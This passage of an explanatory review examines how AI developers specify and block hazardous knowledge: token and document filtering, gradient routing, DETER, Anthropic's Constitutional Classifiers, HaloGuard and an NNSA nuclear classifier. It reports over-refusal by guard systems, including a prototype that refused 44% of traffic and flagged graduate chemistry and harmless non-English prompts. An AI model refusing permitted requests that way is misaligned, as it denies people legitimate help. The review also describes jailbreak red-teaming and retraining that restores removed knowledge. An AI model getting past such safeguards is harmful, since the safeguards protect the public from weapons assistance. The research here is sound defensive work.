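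The figure of 7,000 is best treated as a rough magnitude. The models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the figure seems to depend on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest one trained. The test text also excluded tokens that the autoencoder procedure classed as unrelated, so the measure concentrates on the kind of token the filter targeted and could miss medical knowledge that the procedure fails to detect.

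Token filtering also worked better when measured by exams, which don't have this problem, but the difference was smaller. On two medical entrance and licensing exams, models with either kind of filtering scored close to guessing. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered one on the US licensing exam and on MMLU's medical subjects. They also lost a little biology knowledge, but nothing noticeable in other subjects.

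When the models answered common health questions in their own words, those trained with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One question was whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected. The unfiltered model described laser surgery and injections. The document-filtered model confused the disease with diabetes itself, while the token-removal model gave advice about therapy and empathy, perhaps because the definition of medical content excluded psychology, which therefore stayed in the training data.

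Token removal was also the hardest method to undo by retraining the models on medical text. At the largest size, bringing medical loss back to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

A developer would have to get the specification right before training starts. Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training. A developer who notices a missing topic halfway through training can't fully make up for it by filtering the remaining data.

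### How accurate the labels have to be

The best token classifier still disagreed with 11% of the autoencoder's labels. To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share *r* of the classifier's decisions before filtering. If its accuracy was *a*, the new error rate is

error = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

because a flip spoils a correct label but repairs a wrong one. With *a* = 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first extra errors did the most harm. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and the effect levelled off only when the labels were already poor.

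Coarse labels did far less damage. In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or whole documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. Many token labels must have been wrong, because much of a medical document isn't medical. Yet classifiers trained on these labels filtered only slightly worse than one trained on tokens labelled individually, although the gap was wider for larger models. This is encouraging for real hazards, since experts can label documents much more easily than tokens.

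The two results are compatible because the errors entered at different points. The random flips changed the filter's final decisions, so every flip either let a medical token through or removed a harmless one. The coarse labels were only used to train the classifier, which could average out many of their errors. A word like "the" is common in both medical and non-medical documents, so a classifier won't learn to treat it as medical even if half its appearances carry that label.

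Rathi and Radford also trained a weak classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter model, then used its labels to train a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one at classifying tokens but did consistently worse at classifying documents. This may be partly because the document classifier had fewer training examples, since each document supplies one document label but hundreds of token labels.

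A developer with a poor classifier can also lower its threshold to remove more text. Rathi and Radford varied theirs so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Aggressive filters removed nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and larger models could learn the subjects meant to be kept from what remained. The trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge therefore improved with model size, but aggressively filtered models were worse at everything than those with lighter filtering.

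From this, they conclude that even bad classifiers can make effective filters, given enough training compute. However, they ran the threshold experiment with their best classifier. The experiment shows the downsides of aggressive filtering, but it is weaker evidence that aggressive filtering would make a bad classifier effective. If a classifier gives an unfamiliar hazard the same low score as a cooking recipe, a developer would have to discard the recipes too in order to remove the hazard.

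These experiments don't test what happens when a specification's writers forget an entire branch of medicine, which is their main gap as a test of unlisted content. Random label flips, coarse labels and a weak teacher all leave every branch represented among the examples.

Even perfect labels would not quite identify the right text, because the classifier detects tokens related to medical knowledge, whereas the aim is to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that some medical text may teach a model very little, while other text may improve its medical abilities without containing any medical knowledge. They take the strong results as a sign that relatedness is a good proxy overall, but warn that the classifier could miss a few highly influential tokens. They also used labelling models far more capable than the ones they trained, an advantage that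 the developer of a frontier model wouldn't have.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

The studies of toxic text raised the worry that a model must learn about harmful material to handle it properly. Rathi and Radford tested this for medicine by training their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then trying the models on new examples of each.

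The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The masked model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model didn't learn to distinguish medical questions from ordinary requests well, and refused both at almost the same rate.

Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to learn here because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxicity is harder, since a model trained on polite text has still seen most of the words in an insult. This would also help explain the trouble with document filtering, which blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text by leaving medical terms scattered through the training data.

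One test of this explanation was whether small models could distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Token-filtered models were clearly worse at this than unfiltered ones, but about as good at telling medicine from other subjects. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse all questions about the filtered subject, but would struggle to teach it different rules for different parts of that subject.

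Some of the over-refusal came from the form of the answer. The document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests when it had to refuse with a single marker instead of a sentence. The researchers had removed medical questions from the ordinary requests and didn't choose the rest to be close to medicine, so the experiment provides little evidence about harmless questions near the boundary, where wrong refusals clustered in *BioTIER*.

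### Confining the knowledge to part of the model

Filtering doesn't help with unwanted text that the classifier misses, because the model trains on it like any other text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that might address this problem. When the model trains on text labeled as unwanted, the method blocks the gradients for all weights outside a chosen set, and the developer later deletes that set.

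The chosen weights are also meant to absorb knowledge from unwanted text that has no label. Training on labelled examples first builds up features for the subject in these weights. The features then help predict unlabelled text on the same subject. This leaves less error to correct, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the subject.

In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, the word "California", to one position in the activations of a 303-million-parameter model. The tokens most closely associated with that position came to include Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, although the method had not routed any of them. The developer doesn't control how far a single example extends to related words, so an attempt to remove only knowledge of California might also remove some knowledge of Texas.

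One experiment compared gradient routing with filtering on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. When all the unwanted stories were labeled, filtering was the most robust to retraining. When some lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, though it also made the model worse at other stories.

In a larger test, closer to a real hazard, the team trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed only 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the chosen weights at first damaged the model generally, raising the loss by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then tried to restore the knowledge by training it on two of the papers. The loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on the papers, but only 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving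 the 20 tokens out of the measurement lowered the increase on the papers only to 0.17, so the method had affected more than the listed words.

*Beyond Data Filtering* measured absorption more directly, using an improved version of gradient routing. Its 64-million-parameter model learned from stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The researchers reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They then calculated

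leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token the filter misses has its full effect. Leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models.

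The unlabelled stories were a random sample of the Spanish ones, so each closely resembled thousands of labelled stories. The experiment therefore shows how well the method handles unlabelled stories similar to labelled ones, but not how well it handles a topic that the labels missed entirely.

The labels in the same study's Wikipedia experiment had more realistic gaps. They covered articles classed as biology, but articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also contained some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter removed all four groups. The researchers expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38%, for example, means an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

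| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty on general knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge | 85 million | 92 million | 92 million |

Both filters improved general knowledge because the models used the saved compute to train on more general text. Gradient routing removed the most biology knowledge and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Compared with the weak filter, it removed four points more biology knowledge but lost 31 points more on neighbouring subjects. Its resistance to retraining also came partly from being weaker in general, since a weakly filtered model with equally poor general knowledge ended up recovering biology at the same rate. RMU resisted retraining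 for only 13 million tokens.

*Beyond Data Filtering* acknowledges that filtering might look good enough in this experiment. Its case for gradient routing depends on larger models learning more from the few documents that a filter misses, which an experiment on a 254-million-parameter model can't show.

Roland and colleagues have also tested their switchable modules in a larger model, which had 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off removed about as much knowledge as filtering did when the labels were complete, and far more when they were partial. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

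### Training against the examples

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, trains the model against some of the medical documents that it filters out. It does this for one step after every 50 ordinary training steps, which adds about 2% to the compute used for training.

The specification again starts from a description. The researchers adapted Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine and had Qwen3, an open model, apply it to 50,000 web pages. On 300 pages they labelled by hand, Qwen3 had an F1 score of 0.89. A simple classifier trained on Qwen3's labels scored 0.78.

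They used this mediocre classifier at two thresholds. Filtering needs high recall because the model will learn medicine from any medical document left in the data, so they removed the highest-scoring documents until these made up 20% of all tokens. This caught 99% of the medical documents with a precision of 45%. To choose text to train against, they took only the top 5%, which gave a precision of 94% but a recall of 51%. This set needs high precision because training against a harmless document makes the model worse at something it should know.

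To test the result, they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one.

| Millions of tokens needed, by model size | Document filtering | RMU after filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
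| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, restoring the medical knowledge took nine times as much retraining after DETER as after token filtering. DETER also damaged biology knowledge less than token filtering did, and only slightly more than document filtering. But restoring the medical knowledge after DETER still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. When the researchers continued retraining well beyond that point, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

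Token filtering had a smaller advantage over document filtering here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. At the largest model size, undoing it took about twice as much retraining as undoing document filtering, compared with nearly nine times as much in their experiments. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and set their document filter for high recall, while Rathi and Radford balanced recall against precision. A less selective document filter may therefore capture some of the benefit of labelling tokens.

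The suppression carried over to documents and formats outside the examples. Glarou and Jaggi trained against web pages that made up only about half the medical documents, yet the models also became worse at predicting journal papers and answering exam questions. As with the Spanish stories, this result doesn't show whether suppression extends to topics missing from the examples, and Glarou and Jaggi warn that a narrow selection could leave some branches of medicine under-represented.

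They also tried training against only the medical tokens in each document. This preserved more biology knowledge than training against whole documents, but it made the medical knowledge easier to restore. In the smallest model, retraining took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long as after filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times with whole documents. They suspect that errors in the token labels were partly responsible.

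In DETER, a mistake by the document classifier can affect both filtering and suppression. If the classifier scores a harmless document high enough, the filter removes the document and the model then trains against it. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it as usual, and suppression can counteract this only if its effects spread beyond the chosen examples.

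## Classifiers trained from a written constitution

DETER, filtering and unlearning try to keep a model from knowing the unwanted material, whereas Constitutional Classifiers leave the knowledge in the model and block it in conversation. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in January 2025. It trains two classifiers on conversations generated from a constitution. The input classifier checks what the user sends, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

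### From rules to training examples

In the main experiments, the forbidden side of the constitution covered only chemical weapons. It was short and relied partly on the lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permitted side was much longer and had three groups: harmless chemistry, such as baking; harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as gardening; and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID. A few permitted items, such as ordering a product on Amazon, used wording similar to that of forbidden items but in a harmless context, presumably so that the classifiers wouldn't learn to react to the words alone.

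It took four steps to get from the constitution to the classifiers:

1. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote questions covering the categories.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to them, and a prompted model removed any accidental refusals.
3. The team varied the text by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.
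4. They added ordinary harmless questions and answers from other sources, and fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the whole collection.

Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the output classifier has to decide while the answer is still appearing. After each token *k*, it therefore estimates *p*ₖ, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer and can't resume it, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable. The team used a mixture instead:

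prediction = (1 − ω) · *p*ₖ + ω · max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer too late in only 117 cases.

Sharma and colleagues call the method flexible because a developer who notices a new threat can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without collecting data by hand or changing the main model. They consider data filtering less flexible. They also argue that the method is open to inspection, since anyone can read which categories the classifiers are supposed to block. But a reader of the constitution learns only what its writers intended. Only testing can show whether the generated examples covered each category well and what the classifiers learned from them.

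### Trained and prompted classifiers

The team used the classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the one they had fine-tuned. Sonnet's refusal training alone blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts, and adding the classifiers raised this to 95%.

They compared this with three systems that used a prompted Sonnet as the classifier. The first had only a description of what to block, the second had the description and reasoned in writing before its verdict, and the third had the description and 32 labelled examples from the training set. The trained classifiers blocked more attempts than any of these, caused the smallest rise in refusals on real traffic, and required the least extra computation, at 23.7%.

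In a separate experiment, the team gave the prompted classifier more and more examples, chosen from cases it had got wrong and split evenly between harmful and harmless. Its performance generally improved but still did not match that of the smaller trained classifier, and each added example made the prompt longer.

This result does not clearly show that training on examples works better than reading a description, because the prompted and trained classifiers were based on different descriptions. The prompted classifier was told to check whether a conversation contained or requested information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons. Its instructions included warnings about disguised requests and about being overzealous, but not the constitution's list of forbidden and permitted categories. The trained classifiers benefited from that list because a model had used it to write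 their training examples.

A longer description might have narrowed the gap. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had six language models label real conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, first using a paragraph on each category and then a detailed constitution, which for harassment ran to over 300 lines. With the paragraphs, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations in 1,000. With the constitutions, the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 in 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell 57-fold. Berlin and Swanda credit the improvement to the constitutions' explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target.

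The study gives some reason to think that prompting could have worked better than it did in Sharma and colleagues' test, though models that agree can still all be wrong, and these categories involve less technical knowledge than chemistry. The smallest GPT model in the study also disagreed about ten times as often as the larger ones, so a long description seems to help only a model that can follow it.

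Sharma and colleagues' results also suggest that description and examples work well together. The input classifier was trained with the written description in its prompt and answered in words whether the conversation was harmful. This worked better than training a classifier to give only a numerical score. They offer several possible reasons, including that the prompt specifies the task. They still used a numerical score for the output classifier because it made checking an answer token by token simpler.

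*UniGuard* (2026), a study of small models that screen conversations, found that including written policies in the training data helped most on a test whose policies came from the same domain. The score on that test rose from 64.78 to 70.26, while the gains on two other tests were much smaller.

### What "held-out" meant

The 95% figure comes from 5,681 jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues describe as held out. The attempts all targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons, which the team had chosen in advance, but they used rewordings and attack styles that the team had left out of the training data, including some it had devised specifically against classifiers.

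The test measures how well the classifiers recognise familiar hazards in unfamiliar wording. It is a demanding test of that ability, and the classifiers did well, since no single style of disguise got answers to all ten questions. The test doesn't show whether they would catch a kind of hazardous question that the constitution's writers had overlooked.

Even the wording was not entirely new to the output classifier. The team chose the held-out styles by comparing them with those used to train the input classifier, and a strangely worded question may still get an ordinary-looking answer. The output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest this was partly because the new disguises often made the main model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

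The team also set the blocking thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in the larger collection that the held-out set came from, while limiting false alarms on two sets of mostly harmless questions. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because there were so few thresholds to adjust.

Anthropic also had people try to jailbreak an earlier prototype, which had a broader constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that would get detailed answers to all ten target questions. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None succeeded, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

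In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of a system that blocked chemical-weapons questions. Sharma and colleagues reported that 339 people tried to break it over a week. Four got through all eight questions, and one of them used what the team judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants thus found disguises that the automated test had not included. As before, the questions came from a domain that the constitution covered.

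The classifiers were not supposed to act on hazards outside that domain. Sharma and colleagues give the example of planning a bank robbery, which the chemistry classifiers were not trained to catch. Because the permitted side included harmful subjects outside chemistry, training taught the classifiers to let such requests through and left the main model to refuse them. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* had learned in the same way to treat text about cyberattacks as harmless. This makes sense for a system built of specialised parts, but the system has no protection against a hazard that none of the parts covers.

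In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the main model itself to stop responding harmfully to jailbreaks that had succeeded. The effect did not reliably carry over to new formats, such as from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers.

### The value of describing what is permitted

The permitted categories help the classifiers block jailbreaks as well as avoid false alarms. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from these categories and found that including the examples improved robustness, the share of jailbreak attempts blocked, by over 40%.

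The reason is probably the blocking threshold. Suppose a developer wants to block questions about beekeeping, and the classifier was trained without examples of permitted questions about honey. It may give a request for a honey cake recipe a score of 0.8 because the vocabulary is similar. To allow that request, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.8, which lets through a disguised beekeeping question that scores 0.7. If training on permitted examples lowers the recipe request's score to 0.1, the developer can lower the threshold and block the disguised question. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers at a fixed rate of false alarms, so better recognition of harmless questions showed up as more jailbreaks blocked.

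General harmless text couldn't replace the text written from the permitted categories. The classifiers trained without those categories still had the ordinary questions and answers that the team had collected separately, but they lacked examples written to show where the boundary was.

In a further experiment, the team removed one group of permitted topics at a time. Removing any group lowered performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Harmless chemistry presumably helps by showing that chemistry alone isn't a reason to flag a text. Harmful subjects outside chemistry may help by showing that a harmful tone isn't enough without the chemistry.

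False alarms can also guide the writing of the constitution. In preliminary experiments, the team looked for harmless topics that one version of the classifier refused too often, added them to the permitted side and retrained, which reduced the false alarms. An improved system for the prototype's broader subject refused about 1.74% of traffic instead of 44%. However, the team had expanded the permitted side, adjusted the thresholds and increased the variety of the training data at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the change to the constitution.

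### Conflict with earlier safety training

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers for harmful content from three starting points: a base model with no safety training, a model trained to be helpful and harmless, and a model with additional training to be helpful even when that was harmful. The base model produced the best classifiers.

They suspect that the safety-trained model had already learned a different definition of harm. It might treat all talk of explosives as harmful, for example, whereas the constitution forbids only what relates to chemical weapons. If so, a specification given in later training conflicts with one the model learned earlier, which may never have been written down in full.

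Sharma and colleagues think the third model did worse than the base model for similar reasons. That explanation fits this model less well, because a model trained to help with everything should not be overcautious about explosives. Any such training might instead make a model harder to adapt, regardless of what it teaches the model about harm.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) offers a parallel in systems that screen images. It trained each model under one of five policies and tested it under all five. One model, trained on examples labelled under the policy at one extreme, called everything safe and scored 0% under each of the other four. Training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of having the model copy them, transferred better to other policies when used on the same data.

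The same conflict may have limited the performance of the prompted classifiers in the main comparison. They ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presumably had its usual safety training, while the trained classifiers started from a base model.

### False alarms on expert chemistry

The chemistry classifiers caused few extra refusals in ordinary traffic. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. The effect was larger in chemistry. In 1,000 real chemistry conversations, the main model refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%.

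The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Experts therefore face a much higher rate of false flags, which an average over all users hides because few people ask graduate-level questions.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited abilities, since they may not understand advanced chemistry well enough to tell that a question is harmless. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which supports this explanation.

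The constitution may also be partly responsible for the false alarms on GPQA. Most of the chemistry it permits is everyday or school-level, such as cleaning products, batteries and high-school laboratory work. Its permitted list includes little graduate-level chemistry, though a few items, such as nanomaterials, come close. The classifiers may therefore have learned from the examples that simple chemistry is allowed, but not whether advanced chemistry is. Nobody has tested this by adding advanced topics to the list and measuring the change.

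### Constitutional Classifiers++

A year later, in January 2026, Anthropic published a new version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The classifiers still learn from synthetic examples based on a constitution, which now covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the changes are in how the system uses the classifiers.

The main change is a single "exchange" classifier that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it, because an answer can be hard to interpret alone. This made the system more robust but also increased the compute it needed, so the team added a lighter first stage to decide which conversations need a closer look. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the main model's activations, which adds almost no compute because the model produces those activations anyway. The probe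 passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

The team counted a weakness as serious if one approach got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
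|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final version) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version refused 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop came before the new architecture, because the table shows that the older design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it for this study. The earlier improvement perhaps came from better training data, better thresholds or differences in the traffic. The final version refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

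The evidence on robustness is encouraging but more limited than it appears in the table. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version, sent it about 198,000 queries, and found one serious weakness. They would have found three or four at the older design's rate, so part of the difference could be due to chance. No tester found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the fine-tuned classifier tended to make different mistakes, even though both had learned from the same kind of examples. Combining them blocked more jailbreaks than combining two fine-tuned classifiers. Two models that learn from the same examples in different ways can evidently generalize differently, so each can catch some of the jailbreaks the other misses. The probe seems to have generalized more broadly in at least one respect, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

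None of this tests hazards that the constitution doesn't list, because the target questions all concerned kinds of weapons it covered. The team evaluated the probe on attempts by testers whose work was never in the training data, but this again tests new wording. For future work, they suggest generating examples aimed at the boundary between what is allowed and what isn't.

### HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes two small classifiers trained from a large constitution. The company released them with public weights in July 2026. They check users' requests but not the model's answers. The constitution covers many subjects besides weapons, including fraud, self-harm, privacy and copyright. Its 46 files, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

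Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which shares much of its vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose. For arson, the counterparts include questions from fire investigators. Language models wrote prompts for both sides, so that a classifier couldn't tell them apart by topic or wording alone. Of the 1.26 million training prompts, about 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, 17% are ordinary harmless requests, and 35% are harmful.

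The smaller classifier, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public safety tests, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, a model about nine times as large. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged about 92, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two different sets of error rates for it. In one, it missed fewer harmful prompts than the smaller model and raised slightly more false alarms. In the other, the reverse is true.

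These tests are not entirely independent of the training data. The developers used prompts from the training portions of several of the same collections as style models and hard examples. They excluded the test portions, but the classifiers may have learned what prompts in those collections tend to look like.

The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent mistakes and decided that about half were errors in the tests' labels. Correcting these labels lowered the smaller model's rate of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some corrections are hard to dispute, such as relabelling a request for a joke about men that a test had marked as harmful. But the reviewers judged every case by HaloGuard's constitution, so they would also have counted a real disagreement over what is harmful as an error in the test. The 3.1% rate therefore measures how well the classifier follows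 its own specification, while the 9.5% rate also depends on how far that specification agrees with other people's.

HaloGuard's nearly 3,000 subcategories would suit an experiment on unlisted hazards. Its developers could have left some harmful subcategories out of the training data and tested whether the classifier still caught them, but they report no such test. Neither do the two Anthropic papers. The closest *HaloGuard 1.0* comes is a remark about insults and slurs that aren't part of a request for help, which the constitution doesn't cover. The developers say that the classifier correctly scores an example of these near zero, and that covering them would require new categories and new training data. They also left out a standard test of such language. That is reasonable given the classifier's purpose, but it means they didn't expect the subcategories to give the classifier a general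 sense of what is harmful. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which describes another classifier built on a constitution, also doesn't assume that its constitution is exhaustive, and warns that gaps or ambiguities in it may lead to wrong decisions.

HaloGuard does provide evidence on one kind of unlisted content, which is familiar material in a new language. An early version trained only on English missed many more harmful prompts when they were translated. The developers then added translations of only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat unfamiliar writing systems as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The final version was trained on translations of both harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages.

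This only partly solved the problem. On the developers' multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 22% of harmless prompts in English, but 69% in Indian languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 29% of the prompts in Indian languages and 30% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 45% in English. But in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, only 25% of the prompts were harmful, and the classifier flagged just 23% of the harmless ones. Something else must explain most of the difference, perhaps the quality of the translations or the base model's weaker command of Indian and Southeast Asian languages.

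## Expert judgement written down as rubrics

Anthropic and Astroware AI wrote their own constitutions. Writing one for nuclear weapons is harder, because the people who know most about the danger work for governments and can't share much of what they know.

### Indicators from government experts

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. For about a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of them. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet, as Axios reported in *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

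In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier based on this work, meant to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA couldn't share classified examples of dangerous conversations, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the two sides had no real conversations to label together.

They used two substitutes. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, and kept the list at a secrecy level that let Anthropic see it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA,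 whose experts checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios first described the missed 5.2% as false alarms in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and later corrected the story.

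These figures are enough to work out roughly what the test contained. With no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if *h* is the share of harmful prompts,

0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73

A test of 300 prompts would therefore have had about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless nuclear prompts would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. The result is good, but it only weakly supports Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

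The test also wasn't very independent of the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures come from prompts that weren't used to refine the classifier, and Axios reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. The NNSA's experts supplied the indicators and example prompts and also checked the results, so the procedure would not have revealed any kind of dangerous conversation they had overlooked. They may also have left some kinds out deliberately, because the indicators had to stay below a certain level of secrecy. In that case, the list could be missing some of the most sensitive subjects.

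### The classifier in real use

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. The company said the classifier performed well but published no detection or false-alarm rates. The only people it described catching were its own red-teamers, who were using deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know about the classifier. This was a useful surprise test, although a real attacker would presumably try harder to look innocent.

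Anthropic reported that when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data doesn't capture well.

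The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* made a similar mistake when it dropped news about the pandemic. The mistake in the nuclear case probably arose because the synthetic prompts included too few conversations that resembled anxious questions about the news. The experts' list is a less likely cause, since it was supposed to treat discussion of policy as harmless.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any, so the classifier is pointless. This is a fair point about secrets, but a model might also help an attacker by assembling public facts that are hard to find and combine. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report what the red-teaming found, so outsiders can't judge how much Claude could have helped.

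### One document for each category

The NNSA's indicators are secret, so outsiders can't check how consistently people or models would apply them. Berlin and Swanda at Cisco disclose more about their results on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, but they don't publish their constitutions either.

Berlin and Swanda write one document for each category, with a definition, the elements that must all be present, the order in which to check them, rulings on neighbouring categories, and worked examples. They keep a rule only if removing it would leave some boundary case unsettled. To find such cases, they have models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, a language model traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

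Disagreement between models fell sharply. The study also measured how often three people, and separately three models, failed to agree unanimously. Both groups read the same full documents and judged the intent behind 392 requests from HarmBench, a public safety test.

| Requests without a unanimous label, per 1,000 | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
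| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

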